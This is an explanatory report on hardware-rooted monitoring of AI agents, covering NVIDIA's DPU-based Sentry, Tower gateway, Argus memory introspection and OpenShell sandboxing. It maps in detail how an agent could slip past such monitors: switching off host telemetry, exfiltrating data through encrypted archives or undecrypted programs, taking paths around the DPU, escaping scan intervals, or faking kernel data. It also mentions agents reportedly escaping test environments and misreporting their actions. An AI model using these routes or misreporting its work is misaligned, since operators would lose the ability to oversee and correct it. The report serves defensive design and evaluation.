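# Attested telemetry for monitoring AI agents: how hardware-rooted logs could reveal deviations from intended conduct

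## Why an agent's own logs are not enough

Attested telemetry records what an AI agent does without relying on the host, which is the server, including its operating system, that runs the agent's code and tools. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act over many steps by running code, calling services, and reading and writing files. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and administers the hardware. Operators of any large system collect telemetry, which is data that software gathers automatically and sends elsewhere for inspection. For agents, a program on the host usually collects this data. With attested telemetry, a separate processor makes the records and adds cryptographic evidence of which device and software produced them and whether anyone altered them later. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) describes one such design in *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*.

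### One short task and its log

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a program no longer builds. The agent's language model, which usually runs on other machines, only produces text. The runtime, a program on the host, sends the model its input and carries out the tool calls in the model's output. The runtime passes on the developer's request, and the model replies with a call to read a configuration file. The runtime reads the file and sends back the contents. The model then replies with a shell command that downloads a missing package from a server on the internet and tries the build again. The build succeeds, and the model writes a closing message about what it did.

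Nearly every entry in the log of this task comes from the runtime. Several coding agents log in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for such data. The example trace in GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring* contains a model call, a file read and a second model call. Anthropic's monitoring guide for the coding agent Claude Code lists one event for the user's prompt, one for each request to the model (with its duration and token counts) and one for each completed tool call. All events triggered by the same prompt share an identifier. Google's Gemini CLI adds a separate event for file operations, which records whether a file was created, read or updated.

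The download is recorded in the least detail. Claude Code logs that its shell tool ran, whether it succeeded, how long it took and how many bytes went in and out. It logs the command itself, which includes the server's address, only if someone has set an extra flag. Claude Code also does not pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts, so a download tool does not automatically report to the same collector. GitHub likewise omits prompts, responses and tool arguments by default, and warns that they may contain source code and other sensitive material. That default is sensible for privacy, but it means that an operator who only turns telemetry on may learn that a command ran without learning which one.

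### The self-report problem

An agent's own logs are self-reports in the sense that the software being monitored writes them. The language model writes the closing message to the developer, but ordinary program code in the runtime writes the log, and a runtime that works as designed records harmful commands just as it records harmless ones. The log is vulnerable because the model's commands run on the same host as that code, commonly under the same user account. Unless a sandbox stops them, those commands can reach anything the account can reach, which often includes the runtime's telemetry settings.

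Kovrr, an AI security and governance vendor, drew attention to this in *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents*, after running five coding agents on the same task. Technical documentation of the defaults supports the point for four of them, including Claude Code (Anthropic's guide to tracing its agents), Codex (OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*) and GitHub's Copilot CLI (AWS's *Analyzing GitHub Copilot Usage with CloudWatch and OpenTelemetry*). A tilde in the table stands for the user's home directory.

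| Coding agent | Export to the operator's collector | Where a user can set it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off by default | Shell variables or `~/.claude/settings.json` |
| Codex | Off by default | `~/.codex/config.toml` |
| Gemini CLI | Off by default | `.gemini/settings.json`; environment variables and flags such as `--no-telemetry` override it |
| Copilot CLI | Starts when someone sets an endpoint | Environment variables |

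The developers have blocked some of the obvious ways to interfere with the logs. Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's own configuration file, so a downloaded project cannot redirect the log. Claude Code also ignores repository settings that switch telemetry on or choose its destination, but it lets a repository switch off a category of telemetry unless the administrator's settings, a settings file named at launch or the launch environment fixes the value. A coding agent works in the repository and normally has permission to edit it.

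In July 2026, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) introduced a better remedy. Administrators can now push telemetry settings to every machine, and those settings override environment variables and user settings. Anthropic offers something similar, but locking the destination does not by itself lock the on/off selectors, so a developer's setting can still disable a signal unless the administrator locks those too. Configured properly, these controls prevent the user's account from turning telemetry off. However, the client program still writes the record on the host, so an agent that had gained administrator rights there could modify the runtime, invent events or cut the connection to the collector.

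Some of these failures can go unnoticed. With its exporter set to "none", Codex keeps recording events but sends none of them. If the script that supplies Claude Code's login headers breaks, the collector receives nothing from the session until the script works again. In both cases, the operator's dashboard may look the same as if the agent had been idle. Codex also sends its events in batches and flushes them at shutdown, so a process that dies abruptly may lose its last few events.

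Kovrr points out that many other logs do not have this weakness, and gives CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud service, as an example. CloudTrail's records come from the provider's control systems rather than from the customer's program that made the request. They also include the outcome, such as whether the service authorised the request, while an agent's log may show only that the agent issued a command. Separating the actor from the recorder is thus ordinary practice elsewhere in computing.

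It is harder to tell from Kovrr's evidence how much this matters in practice. The company concedes that none of its six recorded sessions involved an agent trying to avoid being logged, so its argument about tampering rests on how the software is built. Self-reports are also useful, since four of the five agents in the test recorded the shell command together with its output, which may be hard to reconstruct with equipment outside the host. The argument is therefore for using attested telemetry alongside the runtime's log.

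### What a separate recorder is made of

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. A DPU on the server's network path can inspect the traffic that passes through and run monitoring software that does not depend on the host's operating system. NVIDIA, which sells its DPUs under the name BlueField, claims in a post on security for agentic AI that monitoring on the card continues even if an attacker takes over the host. It also claims, in unusually absolute terms, that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the protections the card enforces.

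Moving the log to another processor helps only if people elsewhere can check that processor's output. One tool for this is the cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from any data, whether a single log entry or a whole operating system. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a hash of 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who has kept a file's hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed. A hash of software or its configuration, computed before it is used, is called a measurement.

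A hash alone does not show who computed it, so someone who edits a log entry can compute a new hash for the edited version. Digital signatures address this with two linked keys, a private key *sk* that the device keeps secret and a public key *pk* that everyone may know. The device signs a record *m* by computing *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)), where H is the hash function. Anyone can then check *s* using *pk* and *m*, and the check fails if the record or the signature has changed. Without *sk*, nobody can feasibly make a valid signature for an altered record. But the device does not verify that a record is true before signing it, so a false record can also have a valid signature.

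Anyone relying on *sk* also needs a reason to believe that it is inside a genuine DPU running the right software. Computers address this with a chain of checks at start-up, in which each piece of code measures the next before running it. The chain begins with a hardware component called the root of trust, typically a secret key and a little start-up code that the manufacturer fixes in the chip. No later step checks this component. Attestation, in which a device sends another party signed evidence about the software it is running, depends on the root of trust. If the root of trust is faulty, the later checks can all succeed without providing any assurance.

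### Four claims in one phrase

The word "attested" is often used too broadly. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* promises "attested insights into the runtime behavior of workloads" from a tool that reads a host's memory. The October post on Sentry opens with a summary, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, that lists "attested telemetry" and "tamper-evident records" together as aids to forensic investigation. Suppose a record shows that an agent sent 40 megabytes to an outside address at 14:02, and the operator concludes that the agent stole data. That conclusion depends on four separate claims, each with its own mechanism.

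Equipment can record an event only if it can detect it, which depends on where the equipment sits and what it can read. A DPU on the network path can count the bytes that leave a server, but a command that deletes a file on the host's own disk may send nothing over the network. In that case the traffic log will not include the deletion, and cryptography cannot add it. Missing records are weak evidence for the same reason, since they show that nothing happened only if the equipment would have caught every event of that kind.

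The record must come from a known device running known software, and attestation provides evidence that it does. If someone loaded a modified monitoring program onto the DPU, it could log a false destination address even though the card was in the right place and nobody altered the log afterward.

The log must stay unchanged from 14:02 until the investigator opens it. Signatures on individual records expose edits but not the removal of whole records, because the remaining records are still valid. To expose removals, the log also needs a link between each entry and the next. Without that link, an administrator of the storage system could delete an hour of records without detection, even if they came from a genuine, properly attested DPU that had recorded everything.

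Someone must also judge whether the transfer was a deviation, meaning conduct outside what the operator specified or what the agent's task justifies. Forty megabytes sent to an outside address could be stolen customer data or the backup that the user asked for. Judging this requires comparing the event with a rule or with the task, and even if the record is authentic, the rule may be badly written or the comparison mistaken.

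Hashes and signatures help verify claims about the device that produced a log and about whether the log was later changed. A valid signature does not show whether the equipment recorded enough or whether the agent did anything wrong.

### From intruders to agents

The idea came to AI agents from ordinary server security. In April 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, NVIDIA launched DOCA Argus, software that runs on BlueField cards and looks for threats in AI workloads while they run. NVIDIA said that Argus worked independently of the host, stayed invisible to attackers even after a break-in and detected threats up to 1,000 times faster than existing tools that install nothing on the host. The announcement included no test to support that figure. The stated focus was on protecting AI workloads from intruders, described as "well-known threat actors". At the launch, NVIDIA was already talking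 about defending against agentic AI as well as using it for defense.

By 1 June 2026, the description of Argus had changed. In *NVIDIA adds security features to Vera BlueField-4 STX*, Mitchell (2026) reported new security features for storage systems, including Argus, which now gave visibility into the activity of agents as well as workloads.

*NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, treats the agent itself as the main thing to distrust. It says that several leading AI developers had reported agents breaking out of their test environments, and that some of those agents had misreported what they did. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* reports that NVIDIA also named more ordinary causes of deviation, such as a bug, a missing tool or undefined instructions. NVIDIA compared the situation to the early web, which it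 said became safe once browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages and ran each page in a sandbox. The platform combines OpenShell, open-source software that isolates agents and limits their access to files, networks and processes, with Sentry, which monitors them from a BlueField-4 card. OpenShell can be extended to other makers' processors, but Sentry needs supported hardware.

On 21 October NVIDIA published a fuller account of Sentry, now part of what it calls the OpenShell reference architecture. It says Sentry inspects the traffic between agent and model "without relying on the agent to report its own behavior". The escapes may well explain the timing and the new audience, but NVIDIA had already been offering to monitor AI workloads from a separate card for more than a year. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA"), a German trade report, focuses on the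 fact that one company supplies both the machines that run the agents and the machines that monitor them. The report leaves open whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted conduct, and adds that much will depend on how operators configure the rules.

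## Reading the agent's network traffic from a separate processor

In NVIDIA's reference design, an agent's model, tools and monitor run on different processors. Vera Rubin systems, racks built around graphics processors (GPUs), run the language model. Vera CPUs, the server's main processors, run the agent's runtime and the commands it issues, inside a restricted environment that OpenShell sets up. A BlueField-4 DPU runs Sentry, the monitor, and sits on the server's only path to the model.

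The model can also belong to an outside company. A diagram in a 21 October post on the architecture (NVIDIA, 2026) places the DPU between OpenShell and models from suppliers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and also connects the DPU to "tools and knowledge". Sentry can therefore read the agent's exchanges with its model and with outside services.

September's Open Agent Safety Platform and October's OpenShell Reference Architecture have the same monitoring arrangement. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026), the October announcement also covers desktop machines such as DGX Spark, for agents that run outside a data centre. NVIDIA's product page, *OpenShell*, still used the older name in November. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes Sentry as optional, so an operator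 can run OpenShell without DPU monitoring.

### What OpenShell enforces on the host

In OpenShell, the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces each sandbox's limits on files and networks. NVIDIA says the limits stay in place when the agent runs code it has just written or starts other programs. The sandbox would therefore still apply to the download tool used by the coding agent whose build failed, even though that tool did not inherit the runtime's telemetry settings.

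Network requests from a sandbox go first to a supervisor, a separate program that refuses anything the operator's policy does not allow. For ordinary web requests and those using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, the supervisor can allow reads from a service while blocking writes to it. It keeps the agent's real passwords and access keys outside the sandbox and inserts them only after a request passes its checks, so the credentials the agent itself holds would be of little value if leaked.

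Two further components manage the policies. A gateway distributes them across many sandboxes, and a "policy prover" uses formal logic to check whether the permissions in a policy exceed the organisation's limit. If they do, the prover can identify a specific action that would break the limit.

NVIDIA has tested some of this against hostile agents. Biometric Update describes ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions in which challenger agents tried to get write access to a protected code repository on GitHub. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. A fixed check in OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. This is encouraging, but the test covered nine hours of attacks on one target, was run by the company that makes the software, and concerned OpenShell rather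 than Sentry.

OpenShell also shares a machine with the agent. Its supervisor runs outside the sandbox, but an agent that exploited a kernel flaw to gain control of the host could probably interfere with both. Sentry repeats some of the checks on a processor that the host's administrator account does not control. This helps if the sandbox fails, but much less if the policy is wrong, because an operator who mistakenly permits a destination in OpenShell may well permit it in Sentry too.

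### One request through DOCA Tower

Sentry's gateway is DOCA Tower (DOCA is NVIDIA's software kit for its DPUs). NVIDIA built Tower on Envoy, an open-source proxy, which is a program that receives network requests and forwards them to their destination. Tower inspects traffic in both directions, and because it is a transparent proxy, programs in the sandbox do not need to address it.

Suppose the coding agent, still looking for the cause of the failed build, tries to upload 40 megabytes of build files to a file-sharing site so that an online tool can analyse them, and the supervisor's policy is too loose to block the request. The packets then leave the host and reach the DPU.

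The card's packet-handling hardware can act on packets before any gateway does. Developers program it with NVIDIA's DOCA Flow library, using "pipes" that match packets on fields such as network address and port number, then count, drop or forward them. Packets that match no entry can go to the card's Arm processor cores, where software decides what to do with them and can return them to the hardware. NVIDIA recommends DOCA Flow for firewalls that track connections, and notes that these also work on encrypted traffic because addresses and ports remain readable.

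A firewall of that kind could block the file-sharing site altogether, but it could not read a request to tell a download from an upload, because almost all such traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. The program and the server agree on keys that nobody between them has, and the program checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server.

Tower gets around this by terminating TLS, according to the AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's post on Sentry. Termination works the same way in any proxy that does it:

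1. The proxy answers in the server's place and presents a certificate bearing the server's name.
2. The program in the sandbox accepts that certificate, because the operator has configured the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate issuer.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and reads it.
4. If the request is acceptable, the proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real server and sends the request on.

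The request is in plain text on the DPU between the two connections. Envoy can split it into the method (GET to fetch something, POST to send something), the server's name, the path, the headers and the body. If the supervisor has already inserted a real access key, the key will be readable there too, so it is important to decide what the gateway leaves out of its records.

According to the same summary, Tower checks requests against rules using Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program that takes a structured description of a request and returns a decision. Rules can also depend on what is running on the host, such as the hash of the agent's container (the package of software it runs in), which Sentry gets by reading the host's memory. Tower forwards the request and inspects the reply if OPA allows it, and otherwise blocks the upload at the card.

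### A rule and its record

OPA's rules use a language called Rego. The following rule is an illustration, with invented names, and does not come from NVIDIA:

```rego
package agent.egress

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.agent == "build-fixer"
    input.method == "GET"
    input.host == "packages.example.com"
}
```

The second line sets the answer to "no" unless a later rule changes it. The last block changes it to "yes" when all three conditions hold: the request comes from the agent named build-fixer, it only fetches data, and it goes to the approved package server. The upload fails two of the three. Tower might then write a record like this one, also invented:

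```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-03T14:02:07Z",
  "node": "cpu-tray-17",
  "agent": "build-fixer",
  "container_hash": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "method": "POST",
  "host": "files.example.net",
  "path": "/upload",
  "declared_bytes": 40000000,
  "policy": "agent.egress",
  "decision": "deny"
}
```

An investigator could learn from this record that the agent tried to send about 40 megabytes to a particular site and that the gateway stopped it. The size comes from the request's header, so Tower could refuse the upload before most of the data had left the host. The record does not show why the agent tried to upload the data or which files it chose.

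This rule would block the agent's calls to its own model, which normally use POST, so a working policy would need another rule for the model's address. Allowing only GET also does not stop data from leaving, because a program can send data to the package server by writing it into the path of the address it fetches. Tower could log the path, but someone would have to notice that it looked odd.

### With and without decryption

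An operator may not want to decrypt all traffic, because decryption takes processing power and makes private prompts and company secrets readable on the DPU. Encrypted traffic reveals less, though how much less depends a good deal on what the operator is trying to find out.

| What an investigator wants to know | From encrypted traffic | From decrypted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent connected | Network address and port, often the server's name | Also the exact path |
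| How much it sent, and when | Yes, approximately | Yes |
| Whether it read or wrote | Only a guess from the sizes | Yes, from the method and body |
| What the user and runtime sent to the model | No | Yes |
| Which tool the model called | Only a guess from the pattern | Yes, with its arguments |
| What came back | Size and timing | The content |

Encrypted traffic would be enough to raise an alarm about the 40-megabyte upload, because a large transfer to a new address is noticeable even when no one can read its contents. Telling whether the upload was a theft or a backup would take more than its size and destination.

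The size and timing of network traffic can also reveal something about the agent's work. Many runtimes resend the whole conversation to the model at each step, so the uploads grow as the task goes on, and the reply comes back as a stream of small packets. If three calls upload 30, 34 and 90 kilobytes, an observer might guess that the agent took at least three steps and read something long before the last one, but couldn't tell what it read. The guess is weaker if several agents share a connection, or if the model's supplier stores the conversation so the runtime doesn't have to resend it. Programs can also pad their messages to hide the true lengths. This method identifies an agent by matching its traffic to a pattern, and a change in the supplier's software could stop the pattern from matching.

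Decrypted traffic between the runtime and the model can show even actions that stay on the host, because the model's reply contains the command that the runtime is about to run. When the agent deletes a file on the host's own disk, the instruction to do so crossed the DPU a moment earlier, and the runtime normally reports the result to the model in its next request. NVIDIA's emphasis on the path to the model makes sense because a recorder there can capture most of what the agent set out to do.

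The DPU's copy of the traffic contains the commands and the reported results, which may differ from what happened. A command such as `python fix.py` names a script without showing its contents. If the model wrote the script, its text passed through the DPU earlier, but another program on the host could have generated it. The reported result also comes from the host, so an agent that controlled the host could send a false one. The DPU's copy could still help check the runtime's log. If a command appears in the model's reply but not in the log, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

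### Speed and testing

As of November 2026, there appears to be no public independent test of Sentry and no public measurement of the delay that Tower adds to a request. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports that the "milliseconds" figure in the announcement refers to how fast Sentry can isolate an agent that tries to leave its software boundary. NVIDIA also claims that running Sentry on BlueField-4 raises agent capacity by up to 20%. IT-Online gives the same figure without describing the workload behind it.

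The closest measurements come from Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField*. Tetrate, which sells products based on Envoy, tested a modified version of it on BlueField-3, the previous generation of the card. With ordinary Envoy, one processor core handled 6.6 gigabits per second of encrypted 5-megabyte replies. When Tetrate moved the encryption work to the card's dedicated hardware, the same core handled 13.6 gigabits per second.

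Those test conditions favor the hardware more than an agent's traffic would. Tetrate found little gain in throughput for messages smaller than about 500 kilobytes. A prompt of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) is roughly 400 kilobytes of English text, and most messages are shorter. Envoy also answered the test requests itself with fixed replies, so the test omitted the second encrypted connection that a gateway needs to reach the real server.

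The result for a web application firewall, which reads the body of each request for signs of an attack, is more telling. With 1-megabyte messages, the encryption hardware improved throughput by 47% when Envoy had no extra filters, but by only 11% when this firewall was on. Most of the work was reading the content, which the encryption hardware cannot speed up. Tower has to do the same kind of reading. NVIDIA says that BlueField-4, with 64 cores, has up to six times the computing power of its predecessor, so Tower should have more spare processing capacity than Tetrate's version did. NVIDIA also advertises policy enforcement at up to 800 gigabits per second, but that figure may not apply to requests that Envoy must decrypt and read. The older card's maximum throughput is also unknown, because Tetrate's test with all 16 cores reached the limit of its network near 77 gigabits per second.

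### Where network monitoring fails

A script started by the agent can keep changing files on the host between model calls without sending those changes over the network. NVIDIA's design makes some of this activity visible when the files are on networked storage. The DPU can present that storage to the host as a local drive, so every file request passes through the card. NVIDIA says a component called DOCA Vault then checks which process made the request, which file it is for, and whether it is to open, read or write the file. Vault cannot check requests to a drive inside the server that the host reaches directly. Sentry's memory reading is meant to supply some of the missing information.

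Data can also leave the server without crossing the DPU. NVIDIA claims that the DPU sits on the only path to the model, but not that it sits on the only path out of the server. WWT, a technology company that works with NVIDIA on such systems, says one Vera Rubin compute tray contains two Vera CPUs, four Rubin GPUs, one BlueField-4 and four ConnectX-9 network cards. Traffic between GPUs in a rack travels over NVLink, a direct connection that does not cross a DPU. Traffic on InfiniBand, a type of network for large training jobs, also bypasses the DPU because it goes through the ConnectX-9 cards.

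The coverage of ordinary Ethernet traffic is less clear. According to WWT, all workload and agent traffic that crosses Ethernet between racks passes through a BlueField-4. NVIDIA, however, writes that ConnectX-9 cards carry the workload traffic of tenants (the customers who rent the machines) in the same Vera Rubin systems. The two statements may be compatible, because a feature called BlueField Astra lets the DPU control the ConnectX-9 cards' settings (NVIDIA calls this a "DPU-managed control plane"). This control should let the DPU close a route, but it does not by itself bring the contents of the traffic to Tower for reading. An operator who runs agents on trays with these extra cards would need to check where each card sends its traffic.

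An agent could also avoid the path to the model if it managed to download a small open model and run it on the host's CPUs. Its later conversation with that model would stay inside the server, although Tower could record the download. An agent on a developer's laptop has no DPU in front of it. NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace design addresses this by moving the agent to a managed environment, so that the laptop is, in NVIDIA's words, "the presentation layer, not the execution layer".

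Terminating TLS removes only one layer of encryption. If the coding agent had put its build files in a password-protected archive before uploading them, the decrypted request would still contain data that Tower could not read. The record would still include the upload's size and destination, and the model traffic might contain the command with the password in it, unless a script had generated the password on the host. The operator could block every upload that the gateway cannot read, but that would also stop encrypted backups. Some programs accept only one specific certificate for their server and will not connect through a proxy that substitutes another. The operator must either block those programs or exempt them from decryption, and an agent could use an exempted program to send data that Tower cannot read.

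Finally, a record has to identify the right agent. According to the summary of NVIDIA's October post, CoreWeave, a cloud company, found that one rack of Vera CPUs could support more than 11,000 agent environments at once. Many of them may reach the DPU from the same network address, and some may log in to outside services with the same account. The example rule depends on a field called "agent". If the runtime fills in that field, the DPU again relies on a self-report, and one agent could use another's name.

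IBM has a partial answer in its Agent Identity software, which works with OpenShell. Biometric Update reports that the software can record the person as the "subject" and the agent as the "actor" in an audit log, so an investigator can tell the user's actions from the agent's. Two copies of the same agent working for the same person would still need separate identities. HashiCorp's Vault (unrelated to NVIDIA's component of that name) could provide them by issuing short-lived credentials for each sandbox. With thousands of agents in a rack, the operator would also need a reliable list of which credential belonged to which sandbox, and when.

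## Reading the host's memory from a separate processor

When the coding agent's script edits files between two calls to the model, nothing about the edits has to cross the network. But the host's kernel keeps data in ordinary memory on every running process, including its open files and connections. A device that reads this memory can work out what is running without querying any program on the host. This technique is called memory introspection, and NVIDIA launched a monitoring tool that uses it, DOCA Argus, in 2025.

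### From raw bytes to a list of processes

Direct memory access (DMA) lets devices in a server copy data to and from main memory without the main processor handling each transfer. Network cards use it constantly to fetch and deliver packets. Argus uses DMA to read parts of memory unrelated to packets.

The card receives raw bytes, and Argus needs two maps to interpret them. One describes the kernel's data structures. Linux keeps a structure for each process, with its number, its owner, links to its open files and the address of the next process's structure. The layout varies between kernel versions, so Argus identifies the version before applying the matching map. NVIDIA's *App Shield Programming Guide*, which covers a related library, says this map holds the size and fields of each structure.

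The other map lists the regions of physical memory that the card may read. Some addresses map to the control registers of other devices, and just reading a register can change the device's state. An older NVIDIA manual warns that such reads could crash or freeze the host.

With both maps loaded, Argus can follow the list from one process to the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the map shows a process's number at byte 1,200 of its structure and the address of the next structure at byte 1,100. Argus reads the number, follows the address and repeats this until it returns to the structure where it started. It can follow other addresses from a process to its open files, and from an open socket to a connection's remote address and byte counts.

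A policy engine then discards what is irrelevant and reports the rest. NVIDIA distinguishes events, which describe what is happening, from alerts, which call for an investigation. A third type of message, "system activity", is about Argus itself, for example that it could not find a map for the host's kernel. Argus can log all these messages on the card, but it sends them elsewhere only after the operator sets a destination.

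### Eight records for one command

A deployment guide, NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), tests Argus with the command `sleep 100`, which does nothing for 100 seconds. The command runs on the server, and the administrator then looks for it in the log on the card. The first record is an event named `process_created`, with these fields among others:

| Field | Value in the example |
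|---|---|
| Process number | 2089 |
| Parent's process number | 2047 |
| User number | 1000 |
| Command line | `sleep 100` |
| Folder | `/usr/bin/` |
| SHA-256 hash of the program | begins with `4a193eb6` |
| Start time | 15 September 2025, 13:58:35 UTC (recorded to the nanosecond) |
| Container | Empty |

The parent's number helps in monitoring agents because an investigator can follow it upward from one process to the next and may reach the runtime that started the command.

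Argus logged eight records for this one harmless command: a new process, a new thread, three files loaded into memory (the program and two standard system libraries) and three alerts. In the alerts, Argus classed the program and both libraries as foreign, which its current guide rates as high severity. Most likely, nobody had given Argus a list of approved software for that server. An operator who skipped that step would get high-severity alerts about almost everything.

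### Comparing programs with a manifest

The list of approved software is called a manifest. An earlier version of NVIDIA's guide specifies one SHA-256 hash per program or library, optionally with the file's size, and separate lists for software inside and outside containers. For a container, the reference is its image, the fixed package of files it starts from.

| What Argus compares | When it raises an alert |
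|---|---|
| Hash of a program that runs | The program was not in the image, or has changed |
| Hash of a library that a program loads | The library was not in the image, or has changed |
| Command line and folder | An approved program runs with unexpected arguments or from an unexpected place |
| File size | The size differs from that of the file in the image |

NVIDIA's post on agentic AI also says that Argus checks whether connections follow expected patterns, but the "expected behavior" fields in the current guide include no network addresses. Argus raises connection alerts when a transfer's size or duration exceeds a threshold set by the operator, or when a process takes its input from a remote connection (a "reverse shell", which lets an outsider type commands). The coding agent's 40-megabyte upload could set off the threshold alert.

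The manifest is based on the assumption that containers started from the same image should behave alike. This is reasonable for a program that serves a model all day, but much less so for a coding agent, whose job includes building new programs. Each time the agent builds a program and runs it, the new binary could trigger Argus's "foreign binary" alert. A harmful Python script might not trigger it, because the Python interpreter that runs the script is in the image and its hash still matches. Argus might flag the script's unfamiliar command line, but most of an agent's command lines are unfamiliar. The operator could exempt the build folder from the check, but a malicious program could then run from that folder without triggering the alert.

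### What happens between scans

Argus reads memory at intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and ends between two scans. Operators can set the delay between scans in minutes, seconds or milliseconds, but NVIDIA gives no default in the current guide. A separate setting controls how often Argus reports each GPU's operating data, and its default in the guide is once a second.

A simplified calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows how much the interval matters. If Argus takes an instant snapshot every *T* seconds, and a process starts at a random moment and lasts *d* seconds, with *d* shorter than *T*, the chance of catching it is

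*p* = *d* / *T*.

If a process lasts 200 milliseconds and Argus scans every second, *p* is 0.2. With ten such processes starting at independent times, Argus misses all of them with probability 0.8^10, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

| Time between scans | Chance of catching one 200-millisecond process | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2% | 18% |
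| 1 second | 20% | 89% |
| 0.5 seconds | 40% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 seconds or less | 100% | 100% |

Despite the 89%, Argus would on average catch only two of the ten processes, and the investigator would have no entry for the other eight. The guide lists no separate event for deleting a file, so Argus would have to catch the `rm` command while it ran. If `rm` took 5 milliseconds, a scan every second would catch it once in 200 times.

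The calculation also depends on the processes starting at independent times. If the agent started all ten at the same moment, one scan would catch all or none of them, and the chance of catching any would fall to 20%. If it ran them one after another without a pause, they would run for two seconds in total, and Argus would be certain to catch at least one.

Some traces outlast the process that left them. The current guide includes an event for commands run in Bash, a common Linux shell, and high-severity alerts for clearing or disabling the shell's history. But Bash normally keeps a history only for interactive sessions, and many agents start a new, non-interactive shell for each command. If Argus relies on that history, it would miss those commands unless it detected the shell while it was running. Tower's copy of the model's reply could then be the only record outside the host that the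 agent had issued the command.

The Bash event also seems to conflict with NVIDIA's privacy promise, on its download page *DOCA Argus*, that the software takes information only from kernel structures. Bash keeps its command history in its own memory, and a command can contain a password.

Monitoring software on the host can avoid the sampling problem by having the kernel notify it of every new process. But an attacker who controls the kernel can stop the notifications, and this weakness led to the use of separate recorders.

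This trade-off matters for NVIDIA's unsupported claim that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than software tools that install nothing on the host. Some of those tools examine periodic copies of a server's disk. A tool that did so every 17 minutes would check about a thousandth as often as one that read memory every second, so the figure could reflect little more than how often each tool checks. The figure also doesn't show that Argus is faster than software installed on the host.

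### Earlier monitors on separate processors

Researchers had this idea long before DPUs existed. *Secure Coprocessor-based Intrusion Detection* (Zhang, van Doorn and colleagues at IBM, 2002) explored moving intrusion detection from the host to a secure coprocessor. *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) reported a working monitor that used a coprocessor to check the host's kernel for malicious changes. In tests with 12 real rootkits, which are programs that alter an operating system to hide an intruder, the monitor detected each one within 30 seconds of installation. It slowed the host by less than 1%. More recently, *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) used a small processor that Intel already builds into its systems.

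The hardware is now easier to get, because many data centres already install DPUs for networking. The purpose has also widened. Copilot checked whether the kernel itself had changed, whereas Argus mostly uses the kernel's data to describe what other programs are doing. Argus reports when someone loads or removes a kernel module (an add-on to the kernel), but NVIDIA's list of alerts includes none for changes to the kernel's core code. Argus might therefore miss the kind of attack Copilot was built to catch, and such an attack would make the data Argus reads less reliable.

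Copilot also needed no changes to the host's software. Argus installs no program on the host, but it depends on one of the host's settings. Modern servers have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits the memory that each device can reach. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* instructs operators to put the IOMMU into "passthrough" mode, or to turn it off if the server runs no virtual machines. Both choices generally relax the limits on the server's other devices too. An agent with administrator rights on the host could reverse the setting and restart the server, after which Argus's reads would probably fail. Argus has messages for such failures, so an operator who watches for them should find out.

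### How far the host's memory can mislead

The data Argus reads from the host's memory comes from the host's own kernel, and Argus can check only whether it is consistent and matches the manifest. NVIDIA's description of that memory as "the authoritative source of truth for system activity" is therefore too strong.

An agent without administrator rights can falsify a little of the data read from the host's memory. Linux stores a process's command-line arguments in that process's own memory, so a program can overwrite them after it starts. The program cannot normally change its process number, its owner or the hash of its program file.

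An attacker who controls the kernel can do much more, such as removing a process from the main list. Argus has a high-severity alert for hidden processes. Tools of this kind usually find them by comparing several of the kernel's lists, because a process must stay on some list to get processor time. A more elaborate attack exploits the difference between the addresses that programs use and physical locations in memory. The processor translates between them with a set of tables, and one of its registers identifies the tables in use. A card on the DMA path cannot read that register, so the attacker could switch the processor to altered tables and leave the original data where the card would read it.

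Running malicious code inside an approved process may be simpler. Argus reports new executable memory that did not come from a file, a common sign of this technique. But Node.js and other systems that compile programs while running them create such memory all the time, so NVIDIA classes the report as an event, not an alert.

The kernel maps can also go out of date. In an earlier guide, NVIDIA told administrators to generate new ones after every kernel update. The current version of Argus generates a missing map automatically, and administrators have to do it manually only if that fails. The manual method runs a tool on the host and copies its output to the card, so a compromised host could supply a false map. For a related App Shield application, NVIDIA tells users to generate the reference files at "time 0", when the host is still in a safe state. The earlier guide also limited Argus to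 x86 processors, but NVIDIA has since added support for Arm, which it needs for its own Vera CPUs.

A crowded host could also be a problem. Operators set limits on how many processes, threads and open files Argus follows, and Argus sends a message when the host reaches a limit. These messages would be worth watching on a server with hundreds of agent sandboxes.

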